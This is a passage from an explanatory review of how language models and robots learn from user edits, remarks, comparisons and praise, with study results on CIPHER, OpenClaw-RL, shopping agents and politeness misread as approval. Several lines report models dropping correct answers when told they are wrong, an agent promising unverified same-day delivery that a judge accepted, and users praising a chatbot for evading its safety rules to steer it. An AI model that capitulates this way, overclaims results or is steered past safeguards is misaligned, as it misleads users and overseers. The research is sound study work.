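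The researchers also combined the readings in two ways. First, they trained a single policy on imitation and preference together. Second, they kept all three trained policies, tried each one during use, and increasingly favoured whichever needed the least editing. Every test used 200 new requests and a strong user. The figures show the average amount of editing per word of the draft, so lower is better.

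| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when users stopped editing early. On summaries, imitating a strong user's edits nearly halved the editing needed, but imitating a weak user's edits barely reduced it. Treating edits as preferences worked better than imitation with weak users, but on summaries with a strong user it was worse than no training. This may be partly because the policies trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space, and the researchers had to trim their output.

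Training on both readings together worked well for summaries, but for emails with a weak user it was hardly better than no training. Choosing among the policies never gave the lowest figure, since the system has to try the worse ones on some requests. Its advantage is that a developer doesn't have to know in advance which reading will fail. At their worst, choosing among the policies and training on both readings were each 0.16 behind the best method, so neither was clearly safer than the other. Imitation was 0.58 behind at its worst, and preference was 0.87 behind. The pattern was similar when a different language model played the user.

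### The missing reason

The manager may have written "Hi Tom" because she has known Tom for years, because she dislikes formal emails in general, or because her company uses first names. The right greeting for her next email to a stranger depends on which reason is true, and her edit is consistent with all three.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, which supplied the two writing tasks, describes CIPHER, a system that uses a language model to infer the preference behind each edit and describe it briefly. For a new request, CIPHER looks up the descriptions from similar earlier requests and uses them to write the draft. With GPT-4 as the simulated user, the best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with a system that didn't learn from edits.

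The guesses didn't have to be very accurate to be useful. In the version that saved the most editing on emails, CIPHER's description was closest to the right hidden preference in only 36% of rounds, where random guessing would have scored 25%. This is a rough measure, because a program judged closeness by comparing the wording. But guessing too broadly did harm. Two other methods looked for one preference to explain the user's edits to every kind of document, and on summaries both led to more editing than no learning at all. Because the guesses are written down, a user can read and correct them. If the assistant has noted "prefers informal greetings in all emails", the manager can add "to colleagues".

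### Did she read the rest?

The manager left "Thursday 19 March" unchanged. She may have checked it, skipped it or decided it wasn't worth fixing, and the edited email looks the same in each case.

The more often an editor checks dates, the more likely it is that a date she leaves alone is correct. Suppose 10 drafts in 100 have the wrong date, and she checks half of all dates and fixes any mistake she finds. She corrects 5 wrong dates and leaves 95 dates alone, 5 of which are wrong, or about 5%. If she never checks, 10% of the untouched dates are wrong, and if she always checks, none are. The system can't tell from the edits alone which rate applies, because it doesn't know how many wrong dates she missed.

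The methods differ in what they learn from text the user leaves unchanged. Imitation trains the system to reproduce every word she left alone, and the cost reading scores an unedited draft as perfect, so a fault that users overlook can survive training or even spread. CIPHER keeps its current guess about her preferences when she changes little or nothing. The preference reading learns nothing from an email she sends unchanged, because the two versions are identical, and coactive learning leaves its weights alone for the same reason. Learning nothing is safer when she hasn't read the email, but it discards her approval when she has.

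The experiments with simulated users can't show how much this matters, because a language model processes the whole text before it edits. CIPHER's designers had the opposite problem, because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit a text, even if the text already met the preferences. They therefore first asked GPT-4 whether the text needed any edits.

An assistant could ask the manager to confirm the date before it sends the email. It would then have a verdict on the most important detail instead of her silence, but it would learn little if she clicked "yes" without checking her calendar.

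## How do language models learn from a user's remarks?

When the manager edits the email to Tom, the assistant gets the text she wants but not her reasons. If she types "less formal" instead, it gets part of her reason and has to work out the wording itself. A robot could turn a direction into numbers because it had a list of features and a rule for how far to move. A language model has no such list, but it has learned from a large amount of writing what people usually mean by "less formal".

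### Remarks with and without a direction

Nie, Kolobov and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers*, use coffee to illustrate the difference between directional and non-directional feedback. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional because it shows that the coffee should be cooler, though not by how much. A complaint that the temperature isn't quite right is non-directional because it identifies temperature as the problem but not whether the coffee should be hotter or cooler. A score of two out of ten is less informative still, since it doesn't show that temperature is the problem.

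In a 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ten attempts to find the two numbers that minimised a hidden mathematical function. They always saw the results of their earlier attempts, and in some runs they also received remarks. Non-directional remarks identified which of the two numbers to change, while directional ones gave the slope of the function at the last attempt. Both models did better with remarks than with results alone, and GPT-4, the stronger model, made better use of the less informative ones. The directional remarks contained more information than a remark like "too hot", because a slope has a size as well as a direction.

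Those models are long out of date, but a specific remark still helps more than a bare rejection. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), four models translated English requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions with time limits. They were 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points more accurate when the feedback identified the mistake than when they were only told to try again. In both experiments, the models used the remarks to improve their work on the current task.

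### How a remark becomes a training signal

The simplest way to make a user's remark improve later answers is to have the model revise its answer and then train it on the revision. Early studies did this and left the remark out of the training, according to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way for the model to learn from its original answer without writing a new one.

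In their example, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The system now runs the same model again on the original question, with the complaint added to the prompt as a future message from the user. It doesn't ask for a new answer. It goes through the old one and checks how probable each token, including punctuation, is now that the complaint is in view:

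signal = log π(token | request, remark, earlier tokens) − log π(token | request, earlier tokens)

Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.60 without the complaint and 0.05 with it. Its log-ratio is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.70 to 0.90, its log-ratio is about +0.25. Training then makes tokens with positive log-ratios more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the size of the log-ratio. The model gradually learns to answer as if it had seen the complaint, so the next user gets a plain "YES" without having to complain. Researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

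The user never said how much to change, so the size of each signal comes from the model's reading of the complaint. The model must therefore understand the user correctly, whereas the robots' half-space condition only required the person to correct in the right direction.

The signals can be quite precise. When a user asked for a draft email in a formal, professional tone, the strongest negative signals fell on informal words such as "Quick", "Hey" and "Just". The manager's "less formal" should instead count against "Dear Mr Hale" and barely affect "19 March", because her remark has nothing to do with the date.

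If the user's next message is unrelated, such as a request to multiply 27 by 4, the signals are close to zero. Occasionally they are slightly positive, as they would be if the user had expressed mild approval.

The method has a weakness when it evaluates only the tokens that the model wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that making one token less likely doesn't identify a good replacement. A training step raises the scores behind the other tokens in proportion to how likely they already are. If stopping after "YES" had a probability of 0.30 and the best continuation had a probability of 0.001, stopping would get a good share of the increase and the best continuation would get almost none.

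### Results on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations between users and older chatbots, selected because they contained signs of feedback. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbot answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard maths and coding questions.

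The improvement came from the users' messages. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy the chatbots' answers instead, its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9. Choosing conversations that contained feedback also helped. With a random sample of conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on maths and coding.

The model learned one person's taste much faster, at least with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the user preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. In another test, the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model quickly adapted.

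### A verdict on every turn, a direction on some

Wang and colleagues' system, OpenClaw-RL, separates the evaluative signal in a user's reply (how well the agent did) from the directive signal (what it should change) and trains on both. Many replies have no directive signal. A judge model reads each reply and votes several times on whether the agent's last action was good, bad or neither. The majority vote becomes a reward of +1, −1 or 0, so every scored turn has an evaluative signal.

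The judge also decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. If it does, the judge condenses it into a short hint, and the system compares the model's probabilities with and without the hint, much as before. If it doesn't, the turn has no directive signal. One loss joins the two:

total loss = w₁ × evaluative loss + w₂ × directive loss

Both weights are 1 by default.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Each user had a series of sessions with the agent and never stated the preference in the opening message. The researchers counted the sessions the agent needed before its first reply satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

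| Training signal | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |

The two signals worked best together, but verdicts alone were much faster than directions alone. Directions carry more information per turn, but only some turns have one. The preferences may also have suited verdicts. For example, the teaching assistant was dissatisfied whenever a grading response had fewer than 100 tokens, so the agent could satisfy that user by accident and earn a +1. For the teacher, directions were slightly faster, taking 17.6 sessions against 18.0 for verdicts when the model served only that user.

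How the system used the directions also mattered. The combined method needed 31.0 sessions when the system compared the probabilities of only the token the agent had written, but 10.3 when it compared those of the agent's four most likely tokens at each point. This fits Song and Zheng's warning about replacements.

A system can also remember users' preferences without training the model. Mem0 does this by storing notes. When it served each user separately, it needed 15.1 sessions, almost the same number as training on both signals, but its notes take up space in every later prompt.

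### Learning from the rewritten answer

The model can also write the replacement answer itself. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to give the second answer when it sees the original problem without the critique.

Song and colleagues compare each revision with the average first attempt, so that a successful revision counts for more when the first attempts usually failed. Suppose two of a model's eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after the critiques. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each revision counts for 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Comparing each revision with the average revision would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing.

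Their second method trains the model to predict the critique itself. This teaches it to recognise its mistakes, so it can criticise its own drafts when nobody else does. The table compares both methods with ordinary training on rewards. All scores are for first attempts without a critique.

| Test | Rewards only | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about who is lying | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
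| Maths problems (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Writing, scored from 1 to 10 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

(The maths row is for models trained on a problem set called DAPO.)

Including critiques in the conversation during training wasn't enough on its own. A model trained this way, with rewards for both attempts, reached only 35.2% on the puzzles. Training gave it little incentive to improve its first attempt, because a critique always followed. On both the puzzles and maths problems, learning from revisions also worked less well when the critique was only "correct" or "incorrect".

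A model with 235 billion parameters, rather than people, wrote these critiques. The model that learned from them had 8 billion, so part of the gain may reflect the larger model's skill at the tasks.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) also used a model as critic, so the same reservation applies. The learner gained 16.11 points more from a critique of each step of its reasoning than from right-or-wrong rewards, and 5.27 points more than from seeing a reference solution. The critique mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning failed. To write such critiques, a person would have to follow the whole solution, which is far more work than typing a remark such as "less formal".

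### What shoppers say and what they buy

Online shops have both their users' remarks and a record of what those users bought. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used both to train a shopping assistant on logs from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Purchases served as rewards. A language model sorted the shoppers' remarks, discarding changes of subject and keeping four types, with 8,249 examples in all.

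About 66% added a requirement that the assistant could have worked out from the conversation, the shopper's profile or common sense. Another 8% pointed out that the assistant had ignored a stated requirement, and 2% compared products. The remaining 24% rejected the suggestions without giving any direction.

| Training | Bought product ranked first | Shopper's complaint resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% |
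| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Remarks | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then remarks | 42.1% | 60.2% |

The assistant learned from purchases which products to recommend, and from remarks how to respond to what shoppers wanted. Neither kind of feedback helped much with the other task.

Even rejections that gave no direction were somewhat useful. When Zhang and colleagues left them out of the final stage of training, the share of complaints that were resolved fell from 60.2% to 58.0%. The assistant could presumably work out the reason for some of these rejections from the conversation.

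A language model judged whether each complaint was resolved, and one published example gives some reason to be cautious about its judgments. A shopper wanted an outfit delivered the same day, but the assistant had suggested sets that would arrive the next day. After training, the assistant promised same-day delivery and recommended sets that included two of the same brands as before. The judge counted this as a success, but the example doesn't show that those sets could arrive that day.

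### When a remark misleads

A user may tell a model that a correct answer is wrong. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told chemistry models that their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of their incorrect ones. They treated "wrong" as an instruction to change the answer, without checking whether it was true. This is a problem for any method that reruns a model with the user's remark in its context. If a mistaken remark makes a correct answer less probable, training will teach the model to avoid that answer.

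A vague or badly condensed hint can also do damage. In OpenClaw-RL, the system generates several candidate hints and picks the one that least changes the model's most likely tokens. With a larger agent, learning took about 12.5 sessions using this method. It took 16.1 when the hint was picked at random, slightly worse than the 15.8 for verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues also cap each token's log-ratio. With the cap of 1 used for these users, the comma's −2.5 would count as −1. The cap limits the damage from a drastic misreading, but it also slows learning from a hint that the model interpreted correctly.

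Researchers disagree about how useful ordinary users' remarks are. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had a strong model rewrite answers that users had complained about, then trained another model on the rewrites. Using what the users said helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the way researchers measure the benefit of users' remarks. They planted faults in good answers, for example by changing a database command to delete all users instead of only the inactive ones. A small model repaired 42.7% of these faults on its own and 77.9% with a remark. A remark raised a larger model's rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. With real users' complaints, the small model's rate rose from 26% to 53% and the larger one's from 70% to 89%.

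They then took the planted faults that the larger model had repaired only with the help of a remark. A still stronger model compared the two versions without seeing the remark, and it preferred the repaired one in just 54.6% of cases. For real complaints the figure was 34%, though this is less reliable because people often disagreed with the program that decided whether a complaint had been resolved. Still, the planted faults show that an automatic judge can miss the benefit of a remark. A developer who kept only the remarks that such a judge found helpful would discard many that told the model something new.

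Some useful remarks should not change the model for everyone. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, but the next person who asks for pasta may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to pick out remarks that should apply to all users, and it selected only 47.9% of the remarks.

Other users want behaviour that the developer doesn't. Liu and colleagues found that people sometimes praised a chatbot for getting around its safety rules, to encourage it to go further. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish such users from well-meaning ones, so people could use it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

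### When users are too polite

Someone who has given up on an assistant may still thank it for trying. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a system wrongly counts such thanks as approval. A small language model shopped for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that the users seemed to like, as judged by a separate model that read their reactions.

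In one case, the agent failed to buy the men's loafers that a shopper wanted. The shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The model that rated the reaction gave it the top score, so the agent trained on its own failure. Three of the five agents in this experiment almost stopped buying anything after training on one to three such failures on the first night, and their scores fell from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3. They had few other examples to learn from that night, so each mistake had a large effect.

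Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if they have. It misread 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. The test slightly favoured the new reader, because the instructions used to build it included an example very similar to the loafers case. The new reader also recognised less real approval, identifying 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%.

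For two weeks, four of the next five agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after a single give-up was misread. By day 60 the other four had also declined, to scores between 9 and 22, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They were getting only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

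Interpreting users' remarks more accurately can't help when users are mistaken about the result. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database where the agent made its changes, so they sincerely thanked it after failed tasks. The new system for interpreting remarks correctly recognised their thanks as approval. As a result, 80% of the conversations that the agents learned from were failures.

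A user's thanks are easy to misread because they usually come without details. A remark such as "less formal" is harder to mistake for approval because it asks for a change. But a customer who doesn't know that the agent cancelled the wrong flight has no reason to ask for a correction.

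## Is a direction only a preference in other words?

When the manager types "less formal", she presumably prefers some less formal email to the draft on her screen, so her remark looks like a preference between two drafts, one of them not yet written. If that is all it is, a system could learn just as much by writing the second draft and asking her to choose.

### The argument that it is

Suppose someone sits in a room at 18 °C and says "warmer". If her comfort changes smoothly with temperature, her remark is true exactly when she would prefer the room a little warmer, provided the step is small enough. More generally, let U be her utility, x the present output, v a direction and k the size of a step. Then U rises from x in the direction v exactly when

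U(x + kv) > U(x) for every small enough k

(The rule can fail only where the slope is zero.) The robots' half-space condition is the same requirement for a nudge, stated in terms of cost instead of utility.

Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2021), in *Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles*, use this link to find the lowest point of a function whose values a program can't measure. The program receives only information about whether the function rises in a given direction, or which of two points is lower. When two points are close enough, comparing them shows whether the function rises in the direction from one to the other, so their method for comparisons begins by converting them into directions.

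The more sharply the utility curves, the closer the points must be. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, prove that if the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, comparing x with a point h away gives the right direction unless the slope is smaller than Lh/2. Suppose the person's ideal is 21 °C and her discomfort grows with the square of the distance from it. Comparing her room with one a degree warmer then gives the right direction unless she is within half a degree of her ideal. At 20.7 °C, the right direction is still "warmer", but she would rather stay there than move to 21.7 °C.

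Smaller steps don't always solve this. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which comparisons keep pointing the wrong way even as the step shrinks towards zero. At the same time, the system is approaching a point where the slope is zero, and its distance from that point shrinks faster than the step does.

### Options too close to tell apart

The argument depends on small steps, but people are bad at comparing things that are nearly the same. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one option's utility is higher by 1, the majority of 11 votes picks it about 95% of the time. The same reliability takes about 1,100 votes if the difference is 0.1, and about 108,000 if it is 0.01.

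Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, calculate how many comparisons it takes to estimate the slope in d dimensions with a typical error of ε, assuming that a comparison of two nearly equal options is close to a coin toss. (Comparisons can reveal the slope only up to an unknown scale.) The number grows as d²/ε⁴, or d²/ε³ for smoother functions, and they prove that no method can improve on these rates. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, or 8 times as many for smoother functions. If people made mistakes at a fixed rate below 50%, however close the options were, finding the direction of a single person's slope would take far fewer comparisons, and the number would grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

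Someone in a room at 16 °C can say "warmer" at once, even though she couldn't tell 16 °C from 16.1 °C. A direction is presumably easier to give the further she is from her ideal temperature, while a comparison is easier the more the two options differ. A system can make the comparison easier by offering 16 °C and 20 °C, but her choice between them may not match the direction she would give at 16 °C.

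### One formula for every form

A broader version of the argument treats all feedback as choosing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, suggest that a person who gives feedback picks one option from a set, usually one that nobody has written down, and tends to pick a good one:

P(she picks c) = e^(β·r(c)) / (sum of e^(β·r(o)) over all her options o)

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably she picks the best option. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

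Suppose the manager has four choices. Saying "less formal" would raise the draft's utility by 2, saying "shorter" would raise it by 1, and asking for more detail or saying nothing would leave it unchanged. With β = 1, she says "less formal" 61% of the time, and with β = 3, 95% of the time. A system that hears the remark can infer which rewards would make it likely.

| Feedback | Options the person presumably had | Does she see them all? |
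|---|---|---|
| Preference judgement | The two drafts | Yes |
| Demonstration | Every email she could have written | No |
| Push on a robot arm | Every push she could have given | No |
| Remark | Every remark she could have made | No |
| Praise or criticism | What the system did and what she expected | No |
| Switching the system off | Off, or letting it carry on | No |

Jeon and colleagues offer two ways to interpret a physical correction. A system can assume that the person prefers the corrected motion to the original, which is an ordinary preference between two options. Or it can assume that she prefers the corrected motion to every motion that a different push would have produced, which gives it much more information. So a direction can count as a choice among many options rather than between two.

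Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a robot that uses both readings. When someone says "move farther from the stove", the robot constructs a hypothetical path that differs from the one she saw in the way she described, and learns that she prefers it. It also learns that she prefers this path to those it constructs for other remarks she could have made, such as "move faster". In simulation, using both comparisons worked better than using either alone. Ten people then taught a real arm to fetch a spoon without passing over a pan. Over the whole session, they rated its best path higher after giving remarks than after choosing between pairs of paths, although with remarks the ratings dipped between the fifth and tenth queries.

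The timing of a correction can also carry information, because a person who watches a robot for five seconds before stepping in has reacted differently to the fifth second than to the first. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a method that compares the corrected behaviour with what the robot was doing, and also compares the robot's behaviours just before the intervention with one another.

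*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) also treats different forms of feedback in the same way, but without modelling the person's options. It turns each piece of feedback into a penalty on the actions that the feedback counts against. Under an assumption like the one behind coactive learning, it gives the same kind of bound on the average shortfall whether the person supplied an action, chose between two or gave a rough remark such as "avoid doors". But the bound depends on how much each piece of feedback helps, so some forms may still be more informative than others.

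### When the system gets the options wrong

Treating a remark as a choice from many options is risky, because the system has to guess what the options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper and larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, some wrong guesses about the options did no harm on average, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

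The email to Tom raises the same problem. The manager said "less formal" when she could have said "the date is wrong". A system that assumes she weighed both remarks will infer that the tone bothered her more than the date, when she never checked the date. If the system treats her remark only as a preference for a less formal draft, it learns less but avoids this mistake. When she chooses between two drafts on the screen, her options are at least clear, though she may still have skimmed them.

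*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues that developers should estimate β separately for each form of feedback, because people are more reliable at some forms than at others. It also reports that overestimating β can badly distort what a system learns. The same formula can describe a push and a choice between two drafts, but developers have to observe people doing each to estimate β.

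### Who supplies the alternative

In a preference judgement, the system usually proposes both options, so it can choose what to learn about. In their work on tolerating wrong answers, Xie and colleagues had the system ask only about pairs of motions that its remaining guesses about the goal ranked differently, so that either answer would rule out some guesses. A person who corrects a robot chooses what to correct, and may correct the same fault ten times. But a correction is always evidence against the robot's current guess, whereas an answer to a comparison may confirm it.

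She can also pick one direction out of many. Tao and colleagues prove that finding the best direction in n dimensions takes a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to n, even if every answer is correct. A draft can vary in dozens of ways, and "less formal" singles out one of them. It is unlikely to be the best direction, so it doesn't save all of those comparisons. Checking a proposed direction takes a number of comparisons that doesn't grow with n, but it still needs many. The test by Tao and colleagues uses 3,516 and is guaranteed to be right only two times in three.

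*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down a person's goal further than corrections can. A comparison can rank any two motions, while a correction contrasts two motions from the same starting point. The result covers all possible feedback of each form, so a single comparison may still teach less than a single correction.

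### Praise that depends on what came before

A person whose ideal temperature stays the same can say "warmer" at 18 °C and "cooler" at 25 °C. But her choice between a room at 19 °C and one at 25 °C doesn't depend on the current temperature, at least if her taste is stable.

Even a plain verdict can depend on the learner's current behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. Depending on the participant's group, it spent the first two rounds walking straight through the green squares, taking a safe detour or taking the best route. In the third round every dog began the safe detour, and people rated its first step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise).

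| What people had seen before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walking through the green squares | +9.8 |
| The same safe detour | −18.3 |
| The best route | −10.8 |

People praised the same step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. Their praise was partly a direction, since it meant "better than before". A system that treats praise as a fixed score will get contradictory scores when praise for the same action turns into criticism. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, a method that treats feedback as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the learner's usual performance.

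### Setting a thermostat

A thermostat makes the forms easy to compare because it has only one setting. Suppose a person's ideal temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 16 and 28 °C, and she makes no mistakes. Her ideal is 21 °C. The system tries 22 °C and she says "cooler", which leaves 16 to 22. It tries the middle of that range, 19 °C, and she says "warmer". At 20.5 °C she says "warmer" again, and at 21.25 °C she says "cooler". Her four answers have narrowed the range from 12 degrees to 0.75.

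The table shows how many bits of information one answer provides. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so each halving of the range provides one bit.

| Answer | What it leaves | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "Warmer" or "cooler" at 22 °C | 6 degrees | 1 bit |
| A choice between 19 °C and 25 °C | 6 degrees, if too cold and too hot are equally bad | 1 bit |
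| "Right" or "wrong" about 22 °C, allowing half a degree either way | 1 degree if right, 11 if wrong | About 0.41 bits on average |
| Naming the right degree | 1 degree | About 3.6 bits |

The verdict gives so little information because she will say "wrong" 11 times out of 12, and "wrong" rules out only one degree. If she accepted anything within three degrees, both answers would be equally likely and the verdict would give a full bit. If she can name the right degree, her answer gives nearly four times as much information as a direction.

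The direction and the choice give the same amount of information here, but interpreting the choice requires assuming that a degree too hot is as bad as a degree too cold. Suppose that she finds each degree too hot twice as bad, and her ideal is 22.5 °C. The room at 19 °C is 3.5 degrees too cold, and the one at 25 °C is 2.5 degrees too hot, which counts as 5. She picks 19 °C, and a system that assumes symmetry wrongly concludes that her ideal is below 22 °C. If asked for a direction at 22 °C, she would have said "warmer", and the system would have kept the correct half of the range. Moving the two options closer together shrinks this error but makes them harder to tell apart.

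### When there are two peaks

Learning from directions requires its own assumption, that comfort has a single peak. Suppose instead that a machine's dial has two good settings, 3 with a utility of 5 and 8 with a utility of 9, and that every setting in between is worse than either. The machine starts at 2. The person says "higher" and it moves to 3, where any small change makes things worse. The machine therefore stops at 3 and never reaches 8, even though every correction she gave was right.

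If someone shows her settings 3 and 8 side by side, she will pick 8 about 98% of the time by the Bradley–Terry formula. That one comparison reveals the better peak at 8, which no number of small corrections would reveal, but someone has to think of trying 8. If she compared 3 with 5 instead, she would favour 3, and the better peak would remain undiscovered.

Directions can replace a comparison between two distant points when there is only one peak. Karabag and colleagues ask for the direction at the midpoint, then repeatedly halve the gap until they reach a point almost as good as the better of the two, or better than both. With two peaks, the direction at the midpoint leads to the peak on the midpoint's side of the valley, which may be the lower one.

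COACH has the same limit and is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. Yang and colleagues saw a related problem when their robot improved its path one remark at a time. The robot could cycle among good paths without ever finding the best one, because each step used only the latest remark.

This trouble comes more from small steps than from directions. A person who has used the machine before can say "much higher, past the bad patch", which is still a direction. The manager can polish the email to Tom until no small change improves it, even though a phone call would have worked better. She can say so if she thinks of it, but nothing in the polished email will prompt the idea.

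### Does steering need judging?

In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) propose a way to assess how well students work with AI. Framing means specifying the task beforehand, judging means finding the faults in an output, and steering means giving corrections that improve it. They claim that judging limits how well a student can steer, because nobody can correct a flaw they haven't detected. They also claim that skill at judging and skill at steering don't always go together. A student may spot a fault but ask for a fix too vaguely to get one, or may give clear, confident commands aimed at the wrong thing.

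If the ceiling is real, directions can't extend oversight to work that people are unable to judge. The evidence for the ceiling is thin so far. Apartsin and Aperstein had GPT-4o-mini play 80 students across ten subjects, making each skill either strong or weak, and had GPT-4o grade them on a three-point scale. The steering grade rose by 0.43 points with strong steering and by 0.27 with strong judging. The judging and steering grades correlated at 0.25.

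That pattern would also appear if good judging helped steering without setting a ceiling on it. Under a strict ceiling, skill at steering should barely raise the steering grade of a student who finds none of the real faults, yet the simulated students who were strong only at steering still got better steering grades. Apartsin and Aperstein also describe the ceiling as part of the design of their measure, so the experiment couldn't easily have contradicted it. They plan a study with at least 200 real learners.

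One reply to the ceiling claim is that knowing which way is better may require less than knowing what is right. The person in the cold room doesn't need to know that 21 °C is ideal. A reader who sees that a small bakery has reported emissions as large as an airline's can say "too high" even if she can't work out the correct figure, and repeated answers like this could help a system get closer to it. Both are judging in a sense, since they notice a fault and its direction, but they couldn't write down the right answer and might not recognise it.

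The reply works only for faults that people can notice, and the wrong date in the email to Tom isn't one of them. The volunteers in the robot games steered well without stating any weights, but they could see whether the drone got through the gate. The games therefore don't show that people can steer towards a result they can't judge.

The system's own knowledge can also raise the result above the ceiling set by the person's judgement. If a client tells an AI lawyer to make a contract "safer for me", the system may repair a clause that the client never understood. But the client can't tell whether the system repaired the clause or only made the contract sound more protective.

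## Which form costs people least for what it teaches?

Naming the right temperature gives a thermostat more information than saying "warmer" or "cooler", but it may take a person much longer. A fair comparison of forms of feedback has to measure people's time and effort as well as what the system learns. Researchers usually record time, and many also use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. What the system learned is harder to measure, and some studies leave it out.

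### Fixing the first wrong word

Suppose the manager changes only the first word of the stiff email to Tom, from "Dear" to "Hi", and the assistant rewrites everything after it. Her edit is very small, and the assistant works out how much else to change, much as it would if she had said "less formal". *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation tool that works this way. The annotator reads a model's answer up to the first unsuitable token. The tool lists the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point, and the annotator clicks one or types something else. The tool deletes the rest of the answer, and the model continues from the corrected beginning. The annotator repeats this until the answer is good enough.

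Three annotators used onPanda and two existing tools on 21 image-description prompts. With Argilla, they ranked four of the model's answers and noted whether the best was good enough to train on. With POTATO, they edited the model's first answer by hand. Each annotator handled seven prompts with each tool and never saw the same prompt twice.

| | Fix the first wrong token (onPanda) | Rank four answers (Argilla) | Edit by hand (POTATO) |
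|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 330 s | 336 s | 681 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 516 s | 684 s | 711 s |
| Workload, out of 10 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Prompts with a usable answer | 100% | 52% | 100% |
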